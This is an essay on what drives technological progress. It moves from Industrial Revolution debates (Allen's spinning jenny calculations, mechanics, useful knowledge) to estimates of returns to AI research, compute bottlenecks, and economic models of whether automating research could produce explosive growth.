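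Crafts's figures for steam also leave out spillovers, which may have been substantial after 1850, when smoother-running engines made larger factories practical. Nor do they show how Britain would have grown without coal. An online essay, *Explosive growth from substitution*, points out that population, wages and capital all grew quickly after 1750 while land rents stayed almost flat. If Britain had still depended on land for its fuel and power, land would have become scarcer and rents would have risen sharply. This is a good argument that coal mattered more than a growth account suggests, but it is less convincing about steam engines, since there were few of them before 1830. Early on, coal probably mattered more for heat, especially for working metal, than for power.

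### Did high wages make machines worth inventing?

The economic historian Robert Allen attributes the Industrial Revolution to prices. Labor in Britain was expensive compared with machines and coal, so a labor-saving machine could be profitable there but lose money elsewhere. In his account, only British inventors had a good reason to develop such machines.

Allen (2007), in *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature*, tested this on the spinning jenny. James Hargreaves, an illiterate weaver, built the jenny in Lancashire in the 1760s. A spinning wheel twists one thread at a time, but the jenny's single hand-turned wheel drove a row of spindles, at first 12 and soon 24. A jenny cost about 70 shillings, compared with a shilling or less for a spinning wheel.

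Suppose a woman spins at home for the equivalent of 100 full days a year. If a jenny makes her three times as productive, she can spin the same amount of yarn in 33 days and save 67 days of labor. Allen calculated the yearly return at which ten years of these savings would just repay the price of the machine:

| | England | France |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price of a jenny | 840 pence | 2,800 sous |
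| Spinner's daily wage | 6.25 pence | 9 sous |
| Price in days of wages | 134 | 311 |
| Value of labor saved each year | 417 pence | 600 sous |
| Yearly maintenance | 84 pence | 280 sous |
| Net saving each year | 333 pence | 320 sous |
| Return | 38% | 2.5% |

Other investments returned about 15%, so on these figures the jenny was well worth buying in England but not in France. Around 1790 Britain had some 20,000 jennies and France about 900, even though the French government had promoted the machine. For India, where the data are much thinner, Allen estimated a return of −5.2%.

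Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese (2011), in *The Spinning Jenny and the Industrial Revolution*, objected that hardly anyone would buy such an expensive machine to use it for only 33 days a year. If a woman kept spinning for 100 days a year and sold three times as much yarn, the return would be 139% in England and 54% in France. The jenny would have been profitable in both countries, so prices could not explain why the French ignored it.

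Allen (2011), in *The Spinning Jenny*, replied that spinners probably had "a target level of consumption" and worked less once they could reach it. That is hard to believe, given how poor most spinners were. But the higher returns also assume that yarn keeps its old price, which would fall once many people owned jennies. In *The Spinning Jenny and the Guillotine*, Gragnolati and colleagues later added market size to the explanation, arguing that for some time only England sold enough to cover the upfront cost of the new machines.

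The English wage is also in dispute. Humphries and Schneider (2019), in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, collected more than 2,500 records of hand spinners' earnings. Most spinners produced less than half the pound of fiber a day that social commentators had written a sturdy woman could spin. Their pay was correspondingly low, and it did not rise steeply in the middle of the 18th century, as it should have if high wages prompted the inventions. Halving the English wage in Allen's formula cuts the return on a jenny from 38% to about 8%, which is too little to justify buying one.

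In *Spinning their wheels*, Allen replied that Humphries and Schneider did not know how many hours the women had worked, so low daily earnings did not prove low hourly pay. Much of their evidence on output also came from schools and charities. Allen (2020) considers the high-wage hypothesis "unimpaired".

Humphries and Schneider, in *Losing the Thread*, responded with 1,500 more records and a better argument. Merchants paid for yarn by weight, so it made no difference to them whether a pound took one day or two to spin. Their incentive to mechanize would have come from the price per pound, which did not change as Allen's explanation requires either. This argument is persuasive if merchants made the decision to mechanize. But in Allen's calculation, the spinner buys the jenny herself, so the value of her time matters. Humphries and Schneider add that any comparison with France needs records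 of French spinners' actual earnings, rather than commentators' claims.

High wages may still have encouraged some inventions. Allen has separate evidence that weavers' wages, relative to the cost of machinery, drove the improvement of the power loom. But the jenny, the case Allen examined most closely, no longer gives the theory much support.

### Mechanics, engineers and useful knowledge

Comparisons within England also count against the high-wage theory. Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2023) examined the growth of English counties between the 1760s and the 1830s in *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*. Industry grew in counties that began with low wages and plenty of mechanical skill. Literacy, banks and nearby coal explained little of this growth.

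In Kelly and colleagues' 2020 draft, which compares 41 counties, the share of men working in textiles in 1831 was about 2% higher in a county with 1% more skilled mechanics, and about 6% lower in a county with 1% higher wages in the 1760s. Together with access to markets, these two factors explained 70% of the variation.

Because textile mills might have attracted the mechanics, rather than the reverse, Kelly and colleagues repeated the analysis using the cost of a watchmaking apprenticeship in the mid-18th century, before the mills arrived. They reasoned that it would be low where metalworkers were common. The results stayed the same. Forty-one counties is a small sample, though, and they shared one government and one patent law, so the differences between them can't fully explain why Britain industrialized before France. Wages could have been high in Britain as a whole while industry grew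 in its lower-wage regions. Kelly and colleagues also compare the two countries directly and find that highly skilled workers earned considerably less in England than in France, as one would expect if England had more of them.

Watchmakers mattered because the machines that followed the spinning jenny needed precise metal rollers, spindles and gears. Insurance contracts listed a mill's machinery as "clockmaker's work". In 1799 the owners of one textile mill insured it for £2,950, including £950 for clockmaker's work and £350 for the waterwheel or other source of power.

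Meisenzahl and Mokyr (2012), in *The Rate and Direction of Invention in the British Industrial Revolution*, distinguish inventors from two larger groups that supported them. "Tweakers" debugged inventions and adapted them to new uses, and "implementers" built, installed and ran the machines. Watt depended on both groups for his steam engine. In 1765 he complained that the main obstacle to building engines was always "smith-work", and his engine succeeded partly because John Wilkinson could bore its cylinders accurately enough.

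Meisenzahl and Mokyr collected information on 759 mechanics and engineers. Most had learned their trade as apprentices, and over 40% never took out a patent. This is good evidence for Erdil and Barnett's view that skilled people improve technology in the course of ordinary work, since much of what these men did would not appear in patents or research budgets. The pattern continued after the Industrial Revolution. Meisenzahl and Mokyr cite a 1962 study by John Enos, who found that most productivity growth in petroleum refining came from improvements made after the original inventions.

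Yet Meisenzahl and Mokyr don't believe that craftsmen alone could have produced the Industrial Revolution. Europe had had excellent craftsmen since the late Middle Ages, and if skill had been enough, it should have come centuries earlier. They argue that the "engine of growth" was useful knowledge, of both nature and techniques, which was growing and becoming easier to obtain.

Joel Mokyr, who received half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for this line of work, argues that people soon run out of ways to improve a technique unless they know why it works. During the Enlightenment, scientific societies, public lectures and technical books spread knowledge of which techniques worked and why, along with the belief that people could use this knowledge to improve their lives.

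Steam power fits this account well. Cornish engineers used high-pressure steam early in the 19th century, but the greatest effort to develop it came after 1850, when the theory of heat explained why it saved coal. The spinning jenny fits it poorly, because it owed nothing to science and its inventor couldn't read. Meisenzahl and Mokyr think textiles were not typical of the wider economy. They also argue that high wages can explain why inventors chose to save labor, but not why there was so much invention.

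French cities provide a more systematic test. In 2015 Mara Squicciarini and Nico Voigtländer used subscriptions to the *Encyclopédie*, a reference work that described many industrial techniques, to measure how many people in each city were interested in such knowledge. Cities with more subscribers per person grew faster once France began to industrialize, but not before. General literacy did not predict growth. The timing suggests that technical knowledge had become more useful, although some subscribers might have started factories anyway.

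Invention was also becoming a profession. Walker Hanlon used British patents and biographies to trace the rise of engineers, who made a living by designing and improving things. They patented more inventions than other inventors, and generally better ones, across a wider range of technologies. Some of the specialization now associated with research laboratories therefore began long before companies had laboratories.

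### Penicillin and the MRI scanner

By the 20th century, governments and companies could organize research on a large scale. The two cases that Barnett and colleagues use against medical research, penicillin and the MRI scanner, both come from this period.

For the first ten years after Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in a mold in London, the main obstacle was chemistry. Penicillin broke down easily, and chemists who tried to purify it in the early 1930s gave up. Howard Florey, Ernst Chain and Norman Heatley succeeded at Oxford University, where they began work in 1939 with the help of research grants. In 1940 they showed that penicillin could save infected mice. Wartime industry then made the drug plentiful.

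Production became the obstacle only then. In February 1941 the Oxford team treated a policeman, Albert Alexander, who began to recover but died after the penicillin ran out. That summer Florey and Heatley took the mold to a US Department of Agriculture laboratory in Peoria, Illinois. Researchers there raised the yield about tenfold by feeding it corn steep liquor, a by-product of making starch. They also searched for a strain that would grow well throughout a deep tank instead of only on the surface. The most productive one came from a moldy cantaloupe at a local market, and other laboratories used radiation to produce better strains from it.

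Nearly all of this work was formal research by the OECD's definition, which excludes full-scale production, and governments paid for much of it. Pfizer turned an old ice factory in Brooklyn into a penicillin plant, which opened in March 1944. US penicillin output rose more than 300-fold, from 21 billion units in 1943 to more than 6.8 trillion in 1945.

Barnett and colleagues are right that penicillin production drew on expertise from other wartime industries. Margaret Hutchinson Rousseau, the chemical engineer who designed the first commercial plant, had worked on synthetic rubber and aviation fuel. But Pfizer had been using mold to make citric acid since the 1920s, so some of the necessary industry existed well before the war. Wartime spending paid for research as well as factories. Treating many patients required both the tanks and the more productive cantaloupe strain, because Fleming's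 original mold would have produced very little even in tanks.

The MRI scanner needed even more research from outside medicine, beginning with the physics, which Barnett and colleagues leave out. A scanner detects nuclear magnetic resonance, the way atomic nuclei in a magnetic field respond to radio waves. Physicists first observed this effect in 1938 and first detected it in ordinary liquids and solids in the mid-1940s.

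Laboratories also supplied several of the things Barnett and colleagues list as missing in 1925. Samuel Collins at MIT developed a practical machine for liquefying helium in the 1940s. In 1961 researchers at Bell Labs showed that a superconductor could carry large currents in a strong magnetic field. In 1965 James Cooley of IBM and John Tukey of Princeton published the fast Fourier transform, which turns a scanner's signals into images quickly enough to be useful. Liquid helium was not essential at first, since doctors in Aberdeen were scanning patients in 1980 with a machine that used an ordinary electromagnet.

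Most of what was missing, then, was research in physics, engineering and mathematics. Other industries made the components cheap and reliable, and they could afford to because they had customers long before hospitals wanted scanners. Barnett and colleagues compare this to refrigeration, which the food industry developed and doctors later used to keep vaccines cold.

Two hand-picked examples can't show how often medicine has to wait like this. By contrast, doctors were using X-rays within weeks after Wilhelm Röntgen announced their discovery at the end of 1895, because many laboratories already owned the equipment.

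### Growth before research laboratories

Companies began to set up research laboratories only in the last third of the 19th century, with German dye makers among the first. Yet British output per hour grew 2.06% a year from 1856 to 1873, according to *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2019). US output per hour has grown about as fast since 1987. Britain was a leading economy at the time and did almost none of what statisticians now count as research, so its growth is one of the best historical arguments for Erdil and Barnett's position.

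But those statistics would also have missed research that did take place. Hargreaves spent about three years perfecting the jenny, with support from Robert Peel, a small merchant. Allen puts the cost at no more than £500, or about ten years of a weaver's income. One of Richard Arkwright's backers said they had spent £13,000 on his spinning machine. Two earlier inventors reportedly spent £50,000 to £60,000 on a similar idea that failed. These were deliberate, paid attempts to make something new, with no guarantee of success. Allen calls them research and development, though a growth account for the 1780s would have recorded no formal research.

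The jenny's low cost is another reason to treat growth without laboratories in 1860 as weak evidence that growth would continue without them now. If ideas get harder to find as technology improves, inventors in the 1760s had easier ones to find. A weaver with a patron could transform the cotton industry, but could not improve a modern computer chip.

Inventors' dependence on other skilled people is more likely to have lasted. Around 1750 the French inventor Jacques de Vaucanson built a lathe with a slide rest, which holds the cutting tool steady and makes precise metalwork much easier. British and American toolmakers didn't produce one for another forty years. But nobody in France developed Vaucanson's lathe, and machine tools became a British industry. Kelly and colleagues blame France's shortage of skilled mechanics. AI systems that could invent things but not build, install or repair them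 could face the same shortage.

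## Measured returns to AI research

Estimates of how much growth comes from research are averages over thousands of products, such as drugs, crop seeds and car parts. AI differs from these products because it can increasingly do research itself, so Erdil and Barnett's case against a software-only singularity depends on a separate argument, that AI research also needs chips for experiments.

### Is the whole economy a fair comparison?

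The most important difference is that AI research can speed itself up. When AI software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI systems doing research. Some older technologies had similar feedback loops, since better chips run better tools for designing chips. But Chan, Winter and colleagues argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that AI could do far more of the work on its own successors than those technologies did.

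AI software also improves far faster than productivity in the wider economy. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard falls by about two-thirds a year. At that rate, efficiency doubles in under eight months, while US total factor productivity (TFP), growing at 0.8% a year, takes almost 90 years to double.

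A human researcher takes more than twenty years to raise and train, whereas a company can copy an AI system as soon as it has chips to run it on. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run enough copies to do the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while the leading companies employ thousands of researchers. OpenAI can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens, or word fragments, a day, and the estimate assumes that an AI system needs 500,000 tokens to do a researcher's daily work. It also assumes that AI systems reach expert level and cost no more to run than today's.

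AI research is also too small a part of the economy for a change in its productivity to show up in national growth accounts. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on compute for research, together less than 0.01% of US GDP.

AI research may depend on equipment as other research does, since compute cost more than staff in the same budget. It may also have diminishing returns like other research, because AI researchers too tend to try the easiest ideas first.

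### Estimates for software

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) applies the idea production function to software. Erdil and Besiroglu helped found Mechanize a year later. The paper estimates r, defined as λ ÷ β, which is the number of times a technology eventually doubles when research input doubles. If r is 2, doubling research eventually makes software four times as efficient. If AI systems did all the research and needed no other input, progress would speed up if r were above 1 and slow down if it were below 1.

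Their best data come from Stockfish, a free chess program. They had 255 measurements of how efficiently the program used computing time from 2013 to 2024, and daily counts of the tests its developers ran. The estimated r was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Because they measured research input by counting tests rather than programmers, this is a return on experiments at least as much as on ideas.

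For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress, and they used the number of published authors as the research input. Because one growth rate can't determine several unknowns, they began with deliberately vague assumptions about λ and β, then gave more weight to the combinations that fitted the observed progress. The central estimates of r were all above 1.

Chess gives a reason to distrust those four results. Stockfish's efficiency grew 55% a year and the number of tests grew 23% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the estimate from the full data. In the other fields, the estimates are fairly close to each field's own ratio of growth rates, and there are no detailed data to check them against.

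Ho and Whitfill used the same method for language models and found an r of 1.89. They warn that counting papers in one field misses ideas from neighboring fields. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses residual connections, a technique that came largely from computer vision research.

Another estimate uses the inputs of a single company, OpenAI. From 2022 to 2025, its spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold. Giving compute a weight of two-thirds, roughly its share of research spending, total input grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency grew threefold a year, which puts r just under 1. This method leaves out academic research, whose inputs probably grew more slowly, so the true r may be higher.

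All these AI estimates use the cost of training a system, but the number of AI systems a company can employ as researchers depends on the cost of running them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) relies mainly on running costs, combined with three estimates based on training. Efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year and laboratory staff about 2.4-fold, which gives an r of 1.07.

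| | Research input | r | Range | β if λ is 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Erdil and colleagues: computer chess | Tests | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1.2 |
| Erdil and colleagues: computer vision | Authors | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 0.7 |
| Erdil and colleagues: learning by trial and error | Authors | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 0.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues: logic solvers | Authors | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | 0.3 |
| Erdil and colleagues: linear programming | Authors | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | 0.9 |
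| Ho and Whitfill: language models | Papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.5 |
| Ho and Whitfill: OpenAI | Staff and compute | 0.96 | not estimated | 1.0 |
| Tadepalli: mainly running costs | Laboratory staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 0.9 |

The ranges are 95% intervals for chess and for Tadepalli's estimate, and 90% intervals for the rest. Most of them include 1, so the data don't show whether returns to AI research are above or below the threshold, even setting aside the problem of compute.

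Tadepalli also asks whether the share of research tasks AI can do is growing quickly enough, since many cheap AI researchers would achieve little if essential tasks still needed people. This seems to be the lesser obstacle, because the cost of running AI was the tighter constraint in 80% of simulations.

### Software, chips and the whole economy

The central estimates of β are 0.99 for computer vision and 1.02 for systems that learn by trial and error, compared with about 3.1 for the whole economy and 0.2 for computer chips. In both kinds of software, each doubling of efficiency therefore about doubles the research needed for the next 1% gain, while in chips it increases the research needed by only about 15%. Returns diminish in all of these areas, but much more steeply in the economy as a whole.

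The figure of 1 for software is less certain than it looks. Erdil and colleagues started by assuming β was equally likely to be above or below 1, and the data narrowed the range without moving its middle much. The data constrain r more tightly than they constrain λ or β separately. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation from Epoch AI, uses an r of 1.25 based on the same research but sets λ at 0.4, which makes β only 0.32. The last column of the table sets λ to 1, as the economy-wide estimate does. This puts β for software between 0.3 and 1.2, still far below 3.1.

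The economy-wide estimate is uncertain too. Erdil and colleagues found that US research effort and TFP had risen so closely together that 67 years of data provided only about three years' worth of information for separating λ from β. They also could not rule out, at the usual statistical standard, that measured research had no effect on TFP. That finding supports Erdil and Barnett's doubts about crediting research with all TFP growth, and weakens any claim that AI research must face the steep diminishing returns of the wider economy.

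β is also hard to compare across technologies because a doubling means something different in each. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip is an ordinary step for the industry, while doubling TFP would double what the whole economy makes from the same inputs. A low β therefore doesn't show that a field's researchers have an easier job. It also isn't enough for runaway progress. Chips have had a very low β for decades, but adding transistors did not supply more engineers to improve chips further.

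### A more optimistic reading of the same data

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use much the same evidence in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), but their best guess for r is between 1 and 4. They give most weight to the estimate for computer vision, 1.4, and then adjust upward. Most of the estimates measure only gains in training efficiency. Improvements made after the initial training, such as fine-tuning the model or connecting it to tools, multiply those gains and might raise r by up to a factor of two. Counting new abilities, as well as old ones achieved with less compute, might double r again.

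Eth and Davidson also made a rough calculation for algorithms of all kinds. The median improvement was 28% a year, while the number of US programmers and computer science graduates grew about 7% a year, which implies an r of 4. They advise being especially cautious about this estimate.

Their adjustments are probably in the right direction, but the sizes are guesses. Research on fine-tuning and tools has probably also grown quickly, and counting it would cancel some of the increase.

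Erdil and Barnett cite Erdil's earlier estimates too, and accept that a software-only singularity would be "about as likely as not" if researchers were the only input. So the two sides have fairly similar views on r. They disagree mainly about what happens when the number of AI researchers grows but the number of chips doesn't.

### How compute could limit AI research

The benefit of adding AI researchers without adding compute depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two, which measures how easily one can replace the other. When substitution is difficult, extra researchers are like extra chemists in a bakery with one test oven. A second chemist is useful because one can plan while the other bakes, but a thousandth would mostly wait for the oven.

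Economists often describe this with the following formula, here with equal weights on the two inputs:

research output = [½ × researchers^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Both inputs, researchers and compute, start at 1, and ρ equals (σ − 1) ÷ σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution. If σ is 0.7, ρ is about −0.43. Because ρ is negative, researchers^ρ shrinks toward zero as the number of researchers grows. With compute fixed at 1, research output then approaches (½)^(1/ρ), or 2^2.33, so even unlimited researchers would raise it to only about five times its starting level.

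| Research output with compute fixed | σ = 0.7 | σ = 0.9 | σ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times as many researchers | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times | 4.5 | 17 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 times | 5.0 | 88 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 5.0 | 512 | no limit |

A small change in σ has a very large effect on the limit to output, but little effect on the early gains from adding researchers. With ten times as many researchers, output is only about a third higher when σ is 1 than when it is 0.7. Ordinary economic data rarely include even a tenfold change, so they are a poor guide to what a million AI researchers could do.

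The limit also depends on the equal weights. If compute has a weight of two-thirds, which is closer to its share of OpenAI's budget, the limit falls from 5 to 2.6 at a σ of 0.7, and from 512 to 38 at a σ of 0.9.

A fivefold increase in research output would still speed up progress dramatically, but not for long. Suppose λ and β are both 1, the stock of chips is fixed, unlimited AI researchers arrive at once, and software efficiency, which now triples each year, starts improving at five times the current rate. The growth rate would then fall as ideas got harder to find, and software would be 6.5 times as efficient after one year and 17.5 times after three. On the current trend, with companies adding staff and chips every year, it would be 27 times as efficient after three years. The scenario with unlimited AI researchers would fall behind that trend within about two and a half years.

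Removing the limit doesn't guarantee runaway progress either. If σ is exactly 1 and compute has a weight of two-thirds, doubling the number of researchers raises research output by only 26%. Ho and Whitfill calculate that this cuts the effective r to a third of its measured value, which lowers even their estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63.

### Where the 0.7 comes from

Erdil and Barnett took the figure of 0.7 from a study of labor and capital in US manufacturing because they knew of no good estimate for AI research. They also point out that, of the fields they compared, AI has had both the fastest growth in compute for experiments and the fastest software progress, each at three to four times a year. That fits their view, but a large increase in investment could have raised both. Finally, they note that decades of better programming tools and laboratory equipment automated much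 of researchers' work without a dramatic increase in discoveries. They acknowledge that this is evidence about how well some research tasks substitute for others, not about how well researchers and compute substitute for each other.

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson objects to applying an elasticity of substitution estimated from factories to AI research. Estimates for the wider economy run from about 0.45 to 0.87 and tend to be higher over longer periods, when firms have time to reorganize around whatever is plentiful. AI researchers can also test an idea on a small model first or stop a failing experiment early, options that have no equivalent in a washing machine factory.

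The estimates also measure the effect of adding researchers, but not of making them better. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. If they are right, the fivefold limit on the speedup from unlimited researchers of any ability is too low. The survey is weak evidence, but it is at least about AI research.

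Davidson puts σ between about 0.83 and 1, which implies that limited compute would hardly slow an acceleration until it was well under way. Even so, Davidson gives only a 10–40% chance that software progress could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware.

### The only direct estimates disagree

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ at AI companies, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. If companies can easily replace researchers with compute, compute per employee should rise by more than 1% for each 1% change in relative prices. It rose by 2.58%, so σ is 2.58 and compute would set no limit.

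But experiments may have to grow along with the largest models for their results to apply to those models. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu counted how many experiments a company could afford to run at close to the size of its largest models. The estimate fell to −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

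Neither number deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, so the data contain little information about their effect. Whitfill and Wu warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently. With equal weights, the higher value implies no limit, while the lower value implies a limit of about 300.

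### Do better algorithms make experiments cheaper?

The best reply to the compute objection is that researchers need chips only to run experiments. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability with the same chips. Software progress would then increase both inputs to research, so the fivefold limit, which assumes one of them stays fixed, would no longer apply.

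The reply works only if researchers can keep learning from models of a given ability. More efficient software also improves the company's largest model, so the company can still run only the same number of experiments near the frontier. Davidson answers that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips for a decade. The world can therefore run fewer frontier experiments than it used to, but progress has not slowed. This is a good argument for the world as a whole, but it is weaker for the leading companies because they own a growing share of the chips.

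Small experiments can be informative. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. But predicting how a known design will perform at a larger size is easier than discovering which new design will work best at that size.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT FutureTech tested where AI's efficiency gains had come from. Most of the innovations they tested gave small gains that were the same at any scale and totaled less than tenfold. When the researchers extrapolated to the largest scale of 2025, two other innovations accounted for 91% of the improvement: the switch from an older design to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both save proportionally more compute in larger models.

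An experiment on a small model would therefore have understated how valuable the transformer would be. The finding also suggests that estimates of r are too high for a world with a fixed stock of chips, since some of what looks like software progress came from using the same idea at ever larger scale. Chan and colleagues draw this conclusion too, although they still consider an intelligence explosion possible and call the evidence on compute mixed. However, a company with today's chips already works at a very large scale, so it could keep looking for ideas that work well at that scale and would lose only the extra gain from increasing it.

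### Which parts of the historical pattern carry over

AI research most clearly resembles other research in its dependence on equipment. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways AI research could run short of it. Chips are needed to run experiments, to run the AI systems that do research, and to train the models those systems design. Better software reduces each of these needs but doesn't eliminate any of them. Research could also run short of data, or of people for the tasks that AI can't yet do.

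AI research should also be hard to divide among many researchers. In Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Philip Trammell points out that the usual models assume each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. But some discoveries have to come in order, because an experiment that depends on an earlier result must wait for it even if more researchers are available.

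AI software gets harder to improve as it advances, but by every available estimate the difficulty rises much less steeply than it does for technology in the economy as a whole. Applying the economy-wide β of 3.1 to AI research would therefore overstate its diminishing returns.

The historical share of 20% doesn't apply to AI research, because it comes from research that could not add to its own workforce. Erdil and Barnett could still be right that a software-only singularity is unlikely. The evidence on compute slightly favors their view, since most estimates of r fall below 1 when compute is treated as a fixed input with a large weight. But their case has to rest on the need for experiments, and their central number for that need comes from factories.

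AI companies could produce a better estimate. Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and comparing how much each group improves the software. If researchers with a tenth of the compute found nearly as many improvements, the estimate of 0.7 would be much too low.

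## Models of what automating research would do to growth

Suppose half the time in a research project goes to thinking up hypotheses and half to running experiments. If AI makes the thinking instantaneous, the project takes half as long, and better AI cannot shorten it further unless it can also run the experiments.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to the whole economy in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), and many later models build on it. According to the summary in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), the tasks that people still do can hold growth back, but growth can become explosive if AI fully automates both production and research. Explosive growth means that the growth rate keeps rising until output in the model reaches infinity on a definite date.

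Later models give different results for the period when AI does some tasks and people do the rest. In one, AI makes growth infinite within six years. In another, output in 2040 is only 4% higher than it would have been without any acceleration. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the difference largely to economists' belief that a few slow tasks can hold back the rest of the economy.

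### A condition for explosive growth

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy in which progress in one kind of research makes the other kinds more productive. Growth becomes explosive when:

fY + fS ÷ βS + fH ÷ βH + fA ÷ [(1 − α) × βA] > 1

Each f is the share of tasks AI has automated in production (Y), software research (S), chip research (H) or general research (A). The β for each kind of research is its diminishing returns parameter, and 1 − α is labor's share of income.

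The condition comes from tracing the effects of 1% more AI labor, which is the number of chips multiplied by their quality and by the efficiency of the software. In production, output rises by fY percent once firms have added machines to match, and the extra income pays for fY percent more chips. In software research, effort rises by fS percent, which eventually makes software fS ÷ βS percent more efficient. The same reasoning applies to chip research. General research improves technology by fA ÷ βA percent, and dividing this by labor's share accounts for the extra investment that better technology induces.

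All these gains add to AI labor again. Each round of growth is larger than the last if the gains total more than 1%, and smaller if they total less.

With a labor share of 0.6 and the values of β from earlier research, the condition looks like this:

| What AI automates | β | Weight in the condition | Share that must be automated if nothing else is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Production | none | 1 | 100% |
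| Software research | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Chip research | 0.2 | 5 | 20% |
| General research | 3.1 | 0.54 | 100% is not enough |
| All four equally | | 7.54 | 13% |

Automating production has about twice the weight of automating general research, as Erdil and Barnett would expect. If formal research caused only half of past TFP growth, as they estimate, the weight on general research would fall to 0.27, and production would have nearly four times that weight. But the automation needed across all four areas would rise only from 13.3% to 13.8%, so the historical 20% makes little difference here.

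The weights compare equal shares of tasks, but automating 1% of production replaces roughly 20 times as many workers as automating 1% of research, because the US spends about 20 times as much on labor in general as on research labor. Per worker replaced, general research has about ten times the weight of production.

Chip research is a clearer problem for Erdil and Barnett's ranking, because it has five times the weight of production and employs very few people. But that weight depends on a β for the number of transistors on a chip, whereas the feedback loop depends on how much computing a dollar buys, which may be harder to improve. If β for chips were 1, chip research would have no more weight than production, and explosive growth would require 28% automation everywhere.

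Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. Fully automating software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors produced infinite growth within six years. The 5% matters because the condition requires a total above 1, and software research alone contributes exactly 1. The other sectors add 0.33, three-quarters of which comes from chips.

The baseline assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks. This rules out bottlenecks, because enough AI labor on the automated tasks can always make up for a shortage of people on the others. With a lower elasticity, automated tasks matter less as they become cheap. Suppose AI does tasks that account for 13% of costs, and the elasticity is 0.5. At first, 1% more AI labor raises output by 0.13%, but once AI labor is ten times as plentiful, 1% more raises output by only 0.015%. To keep growth accelerating,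 AI would have to keep taking over new tasks. Davidson and colleagues find that their result still holds with bottlenecks if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

### Why weak links slow the explosion

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti think automating research would raise growth gradually. In their model, every task is essential, and they call the tasks that limit output "weak links."

If AI did some tasks infinitely well and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by:

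[1 ÷ (1 − s)]^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Here s is those tasks' share of costs, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5. Software makes up about 2% of US GDP, so doing all of it infinitely well would raise GDP by only about 2%. If cognitive work makes up a third of GDP, doing all of that infinitely well would raise GDP by 50%. That gain would be 14% if σ were 0.25 and 238% if it were 0.75, so the result depends heavily on σ, which economists have not measured well. Spread over ten years, even the 50% gain would add about 4 percentage points to annual growth, which is large by historical standards.

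These calculations hold the set of automated tasks fixed. In the full model, output funds research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. Jones and Tonetti fitted the model to US data from 1950 to 2023, and they estimate that the automated share of tasks rose from 33% to 81% over that period. Growth eventually explodes in their central case, but output is only 4% higher by 2040, and 19% higher by 2060, than if growth had stayed at 1.4% a year.

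The 4% gain measures only the effect of faster automation, not the total effect of AI, because the 1.4% trend already includes automation at its past pace. The estimate is also very sensitive to research productivity. When Jones and Tonetti added a one-time 25% increase in research productivity, the gain by 2040 rose from 4% to 22%.

In this calibration, doubling research effort eventually makes machines more than four times as productive at the tasks they do, a better return than most estimates for AI software. The result is slower than that of Davidson and colleagues because of two other assumptions, not pessimism about research.

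One assumption is the elasticity, σ. With the rest of the calibration unchanged, a value above about 0.82 would make the acceleration far faster. Existing estimates for capital and labor fall on both sides of that value, although they don't measure quite the same thing. The other assumption is the pace of automation. Jones and Tonetti extend a trend in which the automated share rose by 48 percentage points over 73 years, while the six-year simulation starts with software research already fully automated.

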